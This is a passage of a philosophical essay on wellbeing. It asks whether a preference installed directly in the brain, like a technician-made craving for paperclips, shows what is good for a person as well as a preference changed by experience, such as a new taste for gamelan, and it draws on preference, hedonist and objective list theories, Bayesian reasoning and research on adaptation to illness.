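# Whether directly modified preferences show what is good for a person, compared with modified experiences

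## Two ways to alter a person, and three questions about them

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person who lives it, not how virtuous the life is or how useful it is to others. Many philosophers and economists think that a person's wellbeing depends on her preferences, so that her life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Sometimes an experience changes what a person wants. In principle, someone could also change her wants directly, by acting on her brain, with no experience in between. Philosophers of wellbeing disagree about whether a want produced directly does as much to show, or to settle, what is good for her as one produced by experience.

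Two imaginary cases illustrate the contrast. In the paperclip case, a technician alters a woman's brain so that she wants paperclips above all else, for their own sake. (The example comes from discussions of AI, where the one who wants paperclips is usually a machine.) The technician changes nothing else, including her senses, her memory and her beliefs about paperclips. She still believes they are bits of bent wire that cost next to nothing and hold paper together. She has no plan to sell them and nothing to file, but she would give up her work and most of her friends to have more of them.

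In the music case, a friend plays another woman some Javanese gamelan, which she has never heard before. On the first evening it puzzles her. By the third she can follow how the parts interlock, she enjoys it, and she wants to hear more. Her wants changed because of what she heard, not because anyone altered them directly.

Suppose the listener comes to care about gamelan as strongly and steadily as the other woman cares about paperclips, and that recordings are as cheap as wire. The cases still differ, because the listener has come to know the thing she wants. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) discusses an example of James Griffin's in which this involves more than gaining information. Griffin would like caviar if he trained his palate, but he has not trained it, and a spoonful today would not benefit him. Training would inform him about caviar, but without it he may also get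 nothing out of eating it. The listener's three evenings likewise taught her what gamelan is like and made her able to enjoy it. The technician's operation gave the paperclip-wanter no information, and as the case is described, nothing makes her better able to get anything out of paperclips, apart from the fact that she now wants them.

### What a preference is

To have a preference, as the term is used here, is to want one thing, or to want it more than another, for its own sake. Theories of wellbeing leave out wanting something only as a means, and Heathwood uses an example to show why. A woman wants snow in the mountains only so that she can ski there. She cancels the trip, and then it snows. She has got what she wanted but is no better off. Other cases are less clear. A father may want top marks on his son's report card only for what they will lead to, yet it seems good for the father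 when his son gets them. The paperclip-wanter clearly wants paperclips for their own sake, since they lead to nothing else she wants.

The word "want" also has two senses: a person may be disposed to pursue a thing, or the thing may truly appeal to her. Some addicts pursue things they don't find at all attractive. Some philosophers hold that only what truly appeals to a person bears on her wellbeing. In the paperclip case, suppose that the technician has made paperclips seem wonderful to the person, so that she isn't just acting on a compulsion. This leaves open whether anyone could change a brain in this way without also changing what the person enjoys.

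On the standard account, a preference is satisfied when the thing wanted happens, even if the person feels no satisfaction or never learns of it. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, wanting very much that the stranger recover, and never hearing of him again. The stranger does recover, but Parfit found it implausible that the recovery made Parfit's own life go better. To avoid that difficulty, we can suppose that the paperclips arrive at the woman's own door, so she knows she has them.

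### Three theories and their first verdicts

Philosophers commonly sort theories of wellbeing into three families. *In Defense of Happiness*, an essay on hedonism, lists them as theories of experience, theories of preference or desire, and theories that name certain substantive goods.

Hedonism, the most familiar theory of the experience kind, holds that a person's wellbeing consists only in pleasure and the absence of suffering. (One of the best-known objections is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would supply any experiences a person liked while she did nothing.) A hedonist will think the listener has gained, because she enjoys the music. His view of the paperclip-wanter depends on how the deliveries make her feel. If each one delights her, it does her as much good as an equally delightful evening of gamelan, even though paperclips are a silly thing to want.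 If she feels nothing when the paperclips come, they do her no good, however badly she wanted them.

According to the preference-satisfaction theory, wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, and satisfying a stronger preference counts for more. Applied straightforwardly, the theory implies that both women benefit, and that if the craving for paperclips is stronger, the woman who wants paperclips benefits more from each delivery. Some defenders of the theory accept results of this sort. In a dissertation at Birkbeck, University of London, Mariqueo-Russell defends the view that a person's actual desires determine how well her life goes, against the objection that some actual desires are too bizarre or repugnant to determine this.

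Other preference theorists instead count what a person would want if she were fully informed. This helps with mistaken wants, such as a craving for cherry pie in someone who does not know that she has become allergic to cherries. It is much less clear that it helps with the woman's craving for paperclips, which does not rest on any false belief, so learning no particular fact should make it go away. John Rawls describes a gifted man whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in parks and on lawns, and Heathwood similarly finds it hard to see why vivid knowledge of all the facts must cure him.

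An objective list theorist holds that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants them. His verdict on the listener depends on what is on his list, but such lists often include the appreciation of beauty, and understanding how the parts of a gamelan piece fit together is at least a little knowledge. No such list includes paperclips, and the woman has let her friendships go in order to collect them, so he will judge that the operation has harmed her and that no quantity of paperclips makes up for it. On one hybrid theory, a thing benefits a person only if she wants it and it is worth having, so the listener gains and the woman who wants paperclips does not.

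These verdicts all concern whether paperclips are good for a woman who already wants them, or what she has lost by wanting them. The preference theorist in particular has not yet said whether the technician had any reason to operate.

### Three questions

There are at least three things one might ask about either woman:

1. Is there reason to make the change?
2. Once she has the new preference, does satisfying it benefit her?
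3. If she later approves of the change, is her approval evidence that it was good for her?

People often conflate these, and a familiar argument against preference theories depends on that confusion. Critics argue that if getting what one wants is what makes a life go well, then paperclips are good for the woman who craves them. Since paperclips are cheaper to provide than most of what people want, the kindest thing to do would be to make everyone crave paperclips and then supply them. Critics find this absurd and conclude that the theory must be false.

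The argument has real force against preference theories that measure a life by adding up its satisfied desires and subtracting the frustrated ones. Parfit imagines offering to inject people with an addictive drug. They will then wake every morning for the rest of their lives with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which he will supply at once. These theories seem bound to call this a good offer, but Parfit expected few people to accept it. His remedy was to count only a person's desires about her life as a whole, or about some part of it considered as a whole, which excludes the morning cravings. The remedy works less well for the person modified to want paperclips. If asked after the operation how she would like her whole life to go, she will describe a life with a great many paperclips in it. Heathwood suggests that one might call the addict's craving a bare urge without appeal,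 but one cannot say the same of her desire.

Even if paperclips are good for her now, it does not follow that anybody should have made her want them. Similarly, a glass of water is good for a thirsty guest, but that gives a host no reason to feed his guests salt so that he can then give them water.

In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2013) suggests that whether adding a preference does any good depends on what a believer in preferences values. If she values satisfied preferences in themselves, it would be an improvement to give everyone the extra preference that two and two make four, which nothing could ever frustrate. If she instead values the things existing people's preferences are for, the extra preference is useless, because it brings nobody closer to what they already wanted, and it may do harm by getting in the way. The philosopher Christoph Fehige drew the stricter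 conclusion that satisfied extra preferences are never a gain. In a passage quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*, he says it matters only that preferences "don't have a frustrated existence."

Simple arithmetic shows why the two answers are compatible. Suppose a satisfied want adds *s* to a person's wellbeing, a frustrated want subtracts *f*, and a want she lacks counts for zero. If the woman already craves paperclips, supplying them moves her from −*f* to *s*, a gain of *s* + *f*. If she does not yet crave them, installing the craving and supplying the paperclips moves her from zero to *s*, but she also loses an amount *L* of wellbeing from other things, such as her work and her friends. The operation is therefore worth *s* − *L*.

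Fehige's view amounts to setting *s* at zero. Supplying a woman who has the craving is then worth *f*, which is more than nothing, while operating on a woman who lacks it is worth −*L*, which is nothing at best. So there is no reason to create the craving and good reason to feed it. (Strictly, feeding it only spares her a harm. But she is better off with the paperclips than without them, and that is enough for a benefit in the ordinary comparative sense.)

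If *s* is zero, a life in which every want is satisfied contains no more good than no life at all. Many people who see no point in the technician's operation will not want to go that far, and they do not have to, because the same pair of answers follows whenever *L* is larger than *s*. That might well be true for a woman who drops her friends and her work. But *L* is open to dispute as well, since after the operation she no longer minds about what she has dropped, and it is not obvious that wants she has lost still count. Heathwood imagines wanting for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday and becoming strongly averse to it as the day approaches. It would plausibly be in his interest to stay on the ground, however long he had held the old desire. If lost wants never count, *L* covers only the things that the woman still cares about after the operation, and someone who thinks *s*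 is positive faces the problem of Parfit's offer again.

The claim that extra satisfied wants add nothing also applies to the friend with the gamelan records, who gave the listener a new want. A hedonist can point to her enjoyment to explain why the music is good for her. A preference theorist needs some older want that the music serves, and there very likely is one. Tomasik describes a boy who wants to become a palaeontologist and grows up to take another job. The man has plausibly not betrayed the boy, because the boy's underlying want was to do something that would make him happy, and only his estimate of what that would be has changed. Similarly, the listener may always have wanted beautiful things to listen to. Paperclips serve no want that the other woman had before the operation. If she had been listless for years and had begged the technician for something to care about, they would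 serve an earlier want, and the case for operating would be much stronger.

Conversely, there can be reason to change someone's preferences even if satisfying the new ones would not benefit her. If a kidnapper will free ten hostages only if the technician operates, there is strong reason to operate. An objective list theorist can agree with this and still deny that paperclips will ever do the woman any good. Reasons to change a person include promises, consent and the interests of others as well as her own wellbeing.

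Suppose that a year later someone asks both women whether they are glad of what happened, and both say yes. The listener's answer depends in part on the music, since she would probably have given up after the third evening and said so if gamelan had turned out to be dull. The paperclip-wanter's answer depends on what the technician chose to install. If he had chosen a desire for drawing pins, she would now be praising drawing pins just as sincerely. She also has a motive for approving that has nothing to do with her own good. She wants paperclips above all else, and the operation made her spend her days acquiring them, so she will endorse it as a means to more paperclips even if it has made her miserable.

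Approving of the paperclips is separate from approving of the operation. Tomasik observes that drug addicts who crave another hit wish they did not have the craving, and a paperclip-wanter whom the technician had altered less thoroughly might likewise wish she did not want her heap. He also suggests that a person's response to an event while she is experiencing it should arguably count for most in judging her preference about it, ahead of her prediction beforehand and her recollection afterwards. If that is right, the listener's verdict a year later counts because it reflects responses to the music while it was playing. The paperclip-wanter can also report how she responded to evenings with paperclips, but the operation had already determined those responses.

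A later attitude can also matter without being evidence of anything. In a variant of the skydiving case, Heathwood supposes that he would regret for years not having jumped, and allows that it might then have been in his interest to force himself. His regret would include a desire to have jumped, which jumping would have satisfied, but it would not show that skydiving had some hidden merit. The paperclip-wanter's gladness might count in her favour in the same way, as a satisfied desire to have had the operation, even if it is worthless as evidence. Whether to treat her gladness as evidence or as a satisfied desire depends on whether preferences are signs of what is good for a person or are what makes things good for her.

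## Preferences as signs of what is good, and as what makes it good

Philosophers of wellbeing disagree about how a person's preferences relate to what is good for her. According to the evidential view, her preferences are signs of what is good for her, as opinion polls are signs of who will win an election, and they can be better or worse signs. According to the constitutive view, her preferences make things good for her, as votes make somebody the winner, and there is no separate good for them to indicate well or badly. In everyday life the difference seldom matters, because both views usually favour giving people what they want. It matters a good deal when a preference has been directly modified, as with the woman whose craving for paperclips came from a technician.

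### How economists moved from one view to the other

Economists have treated preferences both as signs of what is good for a person and as what makes it good. Heathwood describes how A. C. Pigou, writing in 1920, still accepted the classical utilitarian doctrine that welfare consists of states of consciousness. Pigou could not measure those states directly, so he proposed to use money as a measure of preferences, and preferences as a sign of welfare. What a person will pay for a thing indicates how strongly she desires it, and the strength of her desire indicates, less directly, how much satisfaction she will get.

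His successors kept using preferences but stopped treating them as a measure of happiness. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, attribute the change partly to the difficulty of measuring happiness and partly to a loss of faith that people were maximising it. Economists came to treat utility as a ranking of a person's preferences, which an observer could infer from her choices. According to Heathwood, later welfare economists held that wellbeing consists in having one's preferences satisfied. His example is John Harsanyi, who in 1977 called this the principle of preference autonomy: in deciding what is good for an individual, the ultimate criterion "can only be his own wants and his own preferences."

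Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that wellbeing cannot be the satisfaction of preferences. People do not always have their own interests in view when they prefer something, they argue, and even when they do, a false belief can lead them to prefer what is worse for them. They propose that economists can instead treat preferences as evidence of wellbeing, since people's preferences reliably indicate what is good for them when they are concerned with their own interests and judge those interests reasonably well. Some preference theorists answer the point about false beliefs by counting only informed preferences, and *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* defends this view. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, rejects it too, holding that even the satisfaction of informed and rational preferences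 does not constitute wellbeing.

In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch breaks the evidential account into three conditions. A person's choices are evidence of what is good for her if she has true beliefs about her options, can competently judge which is good for her, and is aiming at her own wellbeing. Someone who picks up a drink without knowing that it contains arsenic lacks true beliefs about her options. A mildly hungry man who gives his sandwich to a famished stranger is not aiming at his own wellbeing, so his choice is not evidence that going without lunch is good for him.

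To check whether people are competent judges, an economist must already have some idea of what is good for people. Hausman accepts this and relies on platitudes that people can believe without a philosophical theory, for example that enjoyment makes people better off and illness makes them worse off. Hersch reads this as a kind of calibration. The economist finds the kinds of cases in which people's choices agree with the platitudes, and then relies on their choices in similar cases where no platitude applies. Hersch doubts that this favours preferences in particular, because platitudes could be used equally well to support life-satisfaction surveys and other measures, and the measures sometimes rank policies differently. Sarch (2015) objects that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough.

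The woman who wants paperclips has true beliefs about them and about what she is giving up. But she may not be choosing for the sake of her own wellbeing, since she wants paperclips for their own sake and might well take them even if they made her worse off. She is also a poor judge of what is good for her, if it is a platitude that friends are worth more to a person than paperclips. So an evidential theorist has some reason to discount her preference even before learning about the technician.

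### The case for the constitutive view

Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, defends the constitutive view against the philosopher Tim Scanlon. Scanlon holds that people desire things such as friendship and knowledge because they understand that these are good for them. Harsanyi reverses this explanation, arguing that friendship is good for human beings because they want it, given their common nature and needs. On his view, friendship would have no value in itself for solitary creatures that had no desire for company and could not enjoy it, even if they saw that helpful neighbours were useful.

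Harsanyi also argues that, to justify overruling a person's informed preferences, an outsider would need to show that some other standard is a better guide to her interests, and he finds it hard to imagine how anyone could show this. An objective list theorist might reply that Harsanyi takes on the same burden when he overrules her actual preferences in favour of her informed ones. But correcting her factual beliefs does not impose a foreign value on her, while ranking friendship above paperclips on her behalf arguably does.

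Heathwood reports a different argument, by the philosopher Peter Railton, that what is good for a person must be connected in some way to what she would find attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. It is hard to believe that anyone could benefit her by giving her things that will never appeal to her. This is plausible, but it supports only half of what the constitutive view requires. If Railton is right, something is good for a person only if it could appeal to her. It does not follow that whatever appeals to her is good for her, yet something like that must be true if paperclips are good for the woman who craves them. A hybrid theorist, who also requires that the thing be worth having, can accept Railton's argument.

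### What it means to trust a preference

An evidential theorist can ask whether a preference is reliable, as a doctor can ask whether a thermometer is. There is a fact about what is good for the person, and how she came by her preference affects how well it indicates that fact. A constitutive theorist recognises no such further fact, so he cannot ask whether the preference is reliable in this sense. Loewenstein and Ubel report that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman complained about this limitation, pointing out that nobody can use a preference-based standard of welfare to judge whether people choose well, because using it means assuming that they do.

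The constitutive theorist can still ask whether to trust a preference. Votes determine who wins an election, so it makes little sense to ask whether they were accurate about the winner, but one can ask whether the voters understood the ballot paper and whether anyone coerced them. Harsanyi has a counterpart to each question. On understanding, he describes Ron, who has pneumonia and prefers medicine B because he wrongly believes that it works better than medicine A. Ron's informed preference is for A, and for Harsanyi that preference settles what is in Ron's interest. Ron's stated preference is therefore still a sign, though a misleading one, of what he would want if he knew more.

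Compulsion is the counterpart to force. Some people with neuroses wash their hands astonishingly often, against what they truly prefer. Harsanyi calls such preferences spurious and does not count them. He treats Rawls's example of a person who counts blades of grass the same way, because he thinks that the more pointless a person's behaviour looks, the more likely it is that a psychological disturbance lies behind it. Presumably he would say the same about paperclips. But this is a guess about causes, and we don't need to guess in the paperclip case, because we know that the woman is not struggling against her desire and that paperclips truly appeal to her. If he called her desire spurious merely because its object is pointless, he would be judging it by a standard other than her own preferences, which his principle of preference autonomy forbids.

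On the constitutive view, then, her approval can be evidence only of other facts about what she wants, such as what she would want with more information or what she wanted before the technician intervened.

### The argument for distrusting an installed preference

Suppose for now that the evidential view is correct, and that there is a fact about whether paperclips are good for the woman whatever she happens to want. The argument for ignoring her endorsement runs as follows:

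1. Her endorsing a thing is evidence that it is good for her only if she would have been less likely to endorse it had it not been good for her.
2. The operation would have made her endorse whatever object the technician picked, and he did not pick paperclips because they were good for her.
3. So she would have been just as likely to endorse paperclips had they not been good for her.
4. So her endorsing them is no evidence that they are good for her.

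The same argument applies to preferences for things less silly than paperclips. If the technician had chosen at random to give her a preference for Bach's music, her endorsement of it would be equally worthless as evidence, even if the music is in fact very good for her.

Some figures make the reasoning easier to follow, and all the figures in this example and its variations are invented. Let the probability that paperclips are good for her, before anyone asks her opinion, be 0.2. Let the probability that she endorses them after the operation be 0.99 if they are good for her and 0.99 if they are not, the remaining 0.01 being the chance that the operation fails. Now imagine 1,000 women in her position. Paperclips are good for 200 of them, of whom 198 endorse paperclips. They are not good for the other 800, of whom 792 endorse paperclips. Of the 990 who endorse them, 198 are right, which is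 one in five. In the notation of Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence,

P(good | endorses) = (0.2 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.99) = 0.2.

The probability has neither risen nor fallen, so someone who thinks that paperclips are bad for her needs another reason, such as the friends she has dropped. Even if the technician altered a hundred women in the same way and all of them praised paperclips, the probability would still be 0.2.

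A constitutive theorist who counts actual preferences will reject this calculation, because he thinks getting paperclips became good for her as soon as she truly wanted them. But he can use the same arithmetic to estimate the probability that she would have chosen a life of collecting paperclips before the operation, if she had been fully informed about it. If that probability is 0.2, her present enthusiasm leaves it at 0.2 as well. It is a separate question whether he should care what she would have chosen then, when she wants something else now.

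Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, makes a comparison with beliefs that also supports distrust of directly modified preferences. One person reaches a coherent set of beliefs by following her evidence, while another gets one because a rock hit him on the head. Most of us think the first person is more rational, because it matters how people get their beliefs and what sustains them. Friedman finds it plausible that something similar holds for preferences, though she notes that many followers of David Hume would disagree. Strict Humeans don't think preferences can be criticised as irrational at all, and moderate ones require only that preferences fit together.

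Friedman also defines an informed preference more strictly than Harsanyi does. She counts someone's preference between two things as informed only if it is based on information about them. If a shop introduces two ice creams with made-up names and a customer has no idea what is in them, she may prefer one, but not for any reason to do with the ice cream. The woman who wants paperclips knows all about them, yet her preference is uninformed by this definition, because what she knows had no part in producing it. It seems to meet Harsanyi's definition, which requires only that she would still have the preference if she knew the relevant facts. So if a preference theorist says that only informed preferences count, whether hers counts seems to depend on which definition he adopts.

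### What experience adds

Now take 1,000 people who try something unfamiliar, and suppose again that it is good for 200 of them. Suppose also that a person who has tried it approves of it with probability 0.8 if it is good for her and 0.2 if it is not. Then 160 of the 200 approve, and so do 160 of the other 800. The thing is good for half of the 320 who approve, so a person's approval raises the probability that it is good for her from 0.2 to 0.5, even though these people are wrong one time in five. If a second person whose case is alike in the relevant respects tries the thing and also approves, and her mistakes are independent of the first person's, the probability rises to 0.8.

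John Stuart Mill relied on judges of this kind in *Utilitarianism* (1863). He proposed that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, leaving aside any feeling of moral obligation. He called these people the only competent judges. He argued that if a fool disagrees with Socrates about which of their lives is better, it is because the fool knows only his own side of the question.

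On a literal reading of Mill's test, the woman who wants paperclips is a competent judge. She once lived for her work and her friends, she now lives for paperclips, she remembers both lives clearly, and she prefers the second. Millions of office workers have used paperclips for years, and hardly any of them would give up a friend for paperclips. But their disagreement doesn't explain what is wrong with her judgment, because she would be no better a judge if the technician altered them to agree with her. Mill's test needs a further condition, that the judge's preference comes from her experience of the two things. The woman doesn't meet it, because she already knew all about paperclips before the operation and was indifferent to them.

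Harsanyi doubts that even Socrates is well placed to judge, because he thinks Socrates cannot meaningfully compare the fool's satisfaction with his own without a sympathetic understanding of the fool's attitudes and values. A philosopher who lives as a fool for a week may not gain that understanding, since he may still experience the fool's life with a philosopher's attitudes and values.

Loewenstein and Ubel give a more everyday example. A wine connoisseur may get less pleasure than a novice from an ordinary glass of wine, and more only from very fine bottles. Since most wine is ordinary, her education may not have brought her more pleasure overall. They suspect that most connoisseurs would still refuse to reprogram themselves back to their original state, because they would lose the ability to appreciate nuances. But the connoisseur would be refusing with her refined taste already in place,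 much as the woman who wants paperclips would refuse a second operation to remove her craving, so the refusal may not be a competent judge's verdict in favour of refined taste.

This difficulty is central to the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on what she calls transformative experience. Friedman quotes her definitions of two kinds. An epistemically transformative experience teaches a person something she could not have learned without having that kind of experience, such as what an unfamiliar fruit tastes like. A personally transformative experience changes her point of view enough to substantially revise her core preferences. Some experiences do both, and having a first child is a likely example. A new mother learns what it is like to love her own child, and she also comes to want different things. When she says she is glad she had the child, she is drawing on what she has learned, but her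 judgment also reflects the preferences the experience gave her.

How much weight her gladness deserves depends on how much it would have varied with whether parenthood was good for her. If nearly all parents come to approve of parenthood however it goes for them, because attachment to a child brings approval with it, the probability of approval might be 0.9 for those it is good for and 0.7 for those it is not. If the probability that parenthood is good for a parent starts at 0.2, the parent's approval then raises it only to about 0.24. This kind of experience-led change is much more like the technician's operation than like three evenings of gamelan. But people can learn about such experiences without having them. Friedman argues that people know a great deal about parenthood beforehand, including what it costs and what it is like to spend time with children, and she does not see why the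 one missing piece, exactly how it feels, should matter so much.

Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, draw a related distinction between changes that happen because a person learns something new about the world and fundamental changes in what she wants, which involve no new information about anything she already wanted. Philosophers can dispute whether fundamental change ever happens in ordinary life, since in apparent cases the person may only have learned more about how to get what she always wanted. The case of the woman who heard gamelan fits that description if she had always wanted beautiful things to listen to. The paperclip case does not, because by stipulation it involves no new information. So even a philosopher who thinks that all ordinary changes of preference are a result of learning has to treat the technician's work as a different kind of change.

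### Ordinary causes and benevolent engineers

A defender of the paperclip-wanter will say that people do not acquire their ordinary preferences by investigating what is good for them. Harsanyi himself says that most preferences people have not reasoned about come from inborn drives, largely unconscious conditioning, and the example and advice of others. If a craving is suspect because its cause had nothing to do with the value of its object, perhaps a liking for coffee is suspect too.

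But conditioning, as he describes it, depends partly on results. According to what psychologists call the Law of Effect, people tend to repeat what has satisfied them and drop what has frustrated them. A man who has drunk coffee every morning for years would probably have stopped if he had found it disgusting. His preference is weak evidence that coffee is the best morning drink for him, since he has never compared it with most of the others, but it is decent evidence that coffee suits him. In the paperclip case, the woman's craving provides no such evidence, because it did not grow out of any satisfaction that paperclips had given her.

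Some ordinary preferences fail the test. Harsanyi gives the example of someone who dislikes a stranger because the stranger's accent reminds him of a bad teacher. He would have disliked even a delightful stranger with that accent just as much, so his dislike is no evidence about the stranger. Loewenstein and Ubel note that people tend to stay with whatever health insurance or retirement plan their state or employer has set as the default, and that where the defaults differ, so do people's supposed choices. An employee's staying with a plan is therefore poor evidence that it suits her. Anyone who accepts the argument against the paperclip-wanter's endorsement should accept these consequences too, and they do not seem hard to accept. The defender would need to show that all ordinary preferences fail in this way, and the coffee drinker's does not.

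The argument's second premise includes the claim that the technician did not pick paperclips because they were good for her. Suppose instead that a wise and kind engineer studies each woman closely and operates to give her a love only of things that will be good for her. Say the probability that she ends up loving an object is 0.9 if it is good for her and 0.1 if it is not. If the prior probability that the object is good for her is again 0.2, learning that she loves it raises that probability to about 0.69, higher than the 0.5 reached from a single approval after experience.

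The defender is right that an installed preference can be informative, but the information comes from the engineer. Someone who has read his notes and knows what he chose to instal learns nothing more about its value by asking the woman what she thinks of it. Her endorsement is in effect his testimony, and is exactly as reliable as his judgement. He must have based that judgement on something other than the preferences he was about to create. He might have watched how similar people fared with the thing, or asked people who had tried it, which again relies on competent judges. Or he might have relied on platitudes, as Hausman's economist does.

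People sometimes change their own preferences for their own good. Harsanyi describes a lonely man who realises that a few close friends would make his life richer. At first he seeks them out for purely selfish reasons. Then he sees that even his own interests would be better served if he truly cared about them, and he sets about turning his self-centred attitude into real concern. If he succeeds, he has deliberately given himself a new preference. But he chose its object for reasons he already had, and he had to go through with the friendships to acquire it. If his new friends had turned out to be cruel or dull, the project would very likely have failed, whereas no fault in a paperclip could have made the technician's operation fail.

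### Patients who adapt to illness

The argument for distrust relies heavily on what people report after an experience, and research on illness gives some reason to doubt such reports. Loewenstein and Ubel review studies, several of them their own, in which people with kidney failure or paraplegia report moods fairly close to those of healthy people, and much better than healthy people expect to have in their place. This is hedonic adaptation, the tendency of feelings to drift back towards their usual level after a change in circumstances. The tendency is strong, though not universal or complete.

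To check whether the patients were overstating their satisfaction, the researchers telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. They told a random half that the call came from the clinic that treated them, and the other half only that it came from researchers at a local university. The two groups reported the same satisfaction on average. Those who thought the clinic was calling probably did have their illness in mind, because their answers about life and about health were more closely correlated than the other group's.

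A known weakness of general questions about life satisfaction is that people answer them more positively on sunny days. So in another study the researchers gave dialysis patients and healthy people handheld computers that beeped at random times for a week, and recorded their moods at each beep. The two groups' moods differed only slightly.

Another possibility is that illness changes how people use a rating scale, so that a patient's 70 out of 100 means something worse than a healthy person's 70. Such shifts do happen. Older people, for instance, have a different idea of "perfect health" from younger people. The researchers therefore asked people with and without diabetes or emphysema to rate 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute, an unpleasant boss and quadriplegia, before they rated the illness. The patients rated their own illness as less bad than healthy people did,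 but they did not use the scale differently for the other items. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that the adaptation is real. The result rules out a general shift in how patients use the scale, but it does not show whether the patients had learned the truth about their illness or had merely softened towards it, since either would make them rate the illness higher.

The findings are awkward because many of the same kinds of patients would give up a great deal to be well. The researchers asked people with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties, to imagine that they had ten years left to live, and asked how much of that time they would give up to spend the rest with normal bowel function. The median answer was 18 months, or 15 per cent. In earlier research, many dialysis patients said they would give up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys.

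The wish for health also doesn't seem to rest on ignorance of adaptation. In one experiment, researchers asked people to recall good and bad events in their lives and consider whether their feelings had faded faster than they expected. After this exercise, people rated life with paraplegia or an amputated lower leg more highly. The researchers then tested whether the exercise also changed how much people would sacrifice to avoid a disability. They randomly assigned participants to do the exercise or not, and to state the sacrifice either in years of life or in the risk of death they would accept for a cure. The exercise made no significant difference to the sacrifice for any of the four health conditions they asked about.

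Mood and preference here give conflicting signs of how bad an illness is, the kind of disagreement between measures that worries Hersch. A hedonist who goes by these mood records must say that the patients would be giving up too much. Loewenstein and Ubel think instead that people reasonably care about things that mood does not reflect, including the range of activities open to them and the meaning they find in their lives. They recommend consulting both signs and combining them case by case.

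The argument for distrust also applies to mood. If mood returns nearly to normal after a colostomy, kidney failure or paraplegia, then a near-normal mood is almost as likely after a grave loss as after a trivial one. As a sign of how much someone has lost, it has much the same defect as the paperclip-wanter's endorsement. The patients' wish to be well seems to be better evidence, because most of them have known both health and illness, as Mill required, and they still have the wish after an experience that could have ended it. If they had also stopped wanting their health back, philosophers would call that an adaptive preference. Their wish is still imperfect evidence, because they were answering hypothetical questions and may remember health as better than it was.

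The paperclip case is the opposite, because the woman's preference changed and, as far as anyone has said, her feelings did not. Someone could give her one of the handheld computers for a few weeks and compare her moods on days with and without a delivery. This would give a hedonist the fact needed to judge her case.

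## Whether experiences and preferences can be changed separately

The comparison between paperclips and gamelan assumes that a technician can change what a person wants without changing what she experiences. This is easy to accept for plain sensations, since he can make her want paperclips while they look and feel the same to her as before. Pleasure is a harder case, because some philosophers think it is a feeling and others think it is a kind of satisfied desire. If it is a satisfied desire, nobody can make an experience more pleasant without also changing a preference.

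### Pleasure as a feeling

*An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure* defines a felt-quality theory as one on which each pleasant experience is pleasant because of the way it feels. In the simplest version, a warm bath and a good joke cause the same pleasant feeling. People usually come to want whatever gives them this feeling, but the wanting is a separate state. So a technician could make handling paperclips feel wonderful to a woman without making her want them, though she would probably come to want them once she had picked one up. He could also make her crave paperclips but feel nothing when she got them. If this theory is right, modifying experiences and modifying preferences are two different operations.

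The usual objection to the theory that pleasure is a distinctive feeling is that pleasures don't feel alike. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, lists the pressure of a massage, the warmth of sunbathing, the taste of beer and the smell of fresh bread, and doubts that they share any one feeling. He also thinks the theory makes it mysterious why pleasure and pain are opposites, since experiences can feel different without being opposites, as hearing a note on a piano and hearing one on a banjo do. Smuts (2011), in *The feels good theory of pleasure*, answers the first objection by saying that pleasures are alike in that they all feel good. Introspection is unlikely to settle this, since people who attend to the same warm bath disagree about whether they find a pleasant feeling in addition to the warmth.

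### Pleasure as a satisfied desire

Heathwood proposes instead that a sensation is pleasant when the person who has it wants to be having it. He refines this with a series of cases. Someone who cleans a cut with alcohol may want to feel the sting, because it tells him that the alcohol is working, but the sting is still painful. So the person must want the sensation for its own sake. A man who has longed for the sugary cereal of his childhood finally tastes it and finds it far too sweet. So he must want the sensation while he is having it, and an earlier wish is not enough. Finally, a man might wish that he were smelling roses and not notice that he is smelling them already. So his desire must be about the very sensation he is having. The result is this definition:

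A sensation is a sensory pleasure at a given time if and only if the person who has it wants, at that time and for its own sake, that this very sensation be occurring.

Pain is the reverse, a sensation that the person wants not to be having, which explains why the two are opposites.

Heathwood extends the theory beyond sensations in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006). He argues that to be pleased that something is so is to want it to be so for its own sake and to believe that it is so. If he is right, the best versions of hedonism and the preference-satisfaction theory are the same theory.

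The woman in the paperclip case wants paperclips for their own sake and can see them on her doorstep. This meets both of Heathwood's conditions, so she is pleased to have them, and a hedonist doesn't need to ask separately how the deliveries make her feel. She could still fail to enjoy a delivery if her desire vanished as the box arrived, as the man's desire for the cereal did at the first mouthful. But she could not go on truly wanting paperclips, know that she had them, and take no pleasure in having them.

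On this theory, the gamelan listener's enjoyment of the music by the third evening already involved wanting, for its own sake, to be hearing it. The enjoyment did not come first and produce the preference afterwards. Both women therefore underwent a change in what they wanted, but the change came about in different ways.

Fred Feldman offered a counterexample to theories of this kind. A scientist makes himself dizzy to study dizziness. Over time he loses interest in the research but keeps spinning because he has come to want the dizziness for itself. Feldman thinks the feeling might still not be a pleasure. Heathwood replies that if the scientist truly favours the sensation for itself, then he is attracted to it, and therefore likes it and finds it pleasant. Finding dizziness pleasant is odd, but no odder than wanting to be dizzy for its own sake. Heathwood's mother finds spicy food painful,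 but she would be wrong to conclude that her son cannot be enjoying his vindaloo.

The inference from wanting a sensation to liking it is the doubtful step. A felt-quality theorist will say that a person can want a sensation for its own sake and still not enjoy it when it comes.

### Whether satisfied desires have to feel like anything

Feldman's example of the scientist raises the question of how pleasure could make no difference to what an experience is like. In *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, Pallies and Dietz put this question to anyone who explains pleasure by an attitude such as desire or attraction. Having the attitude either always involves some characteristic feeling or does not.

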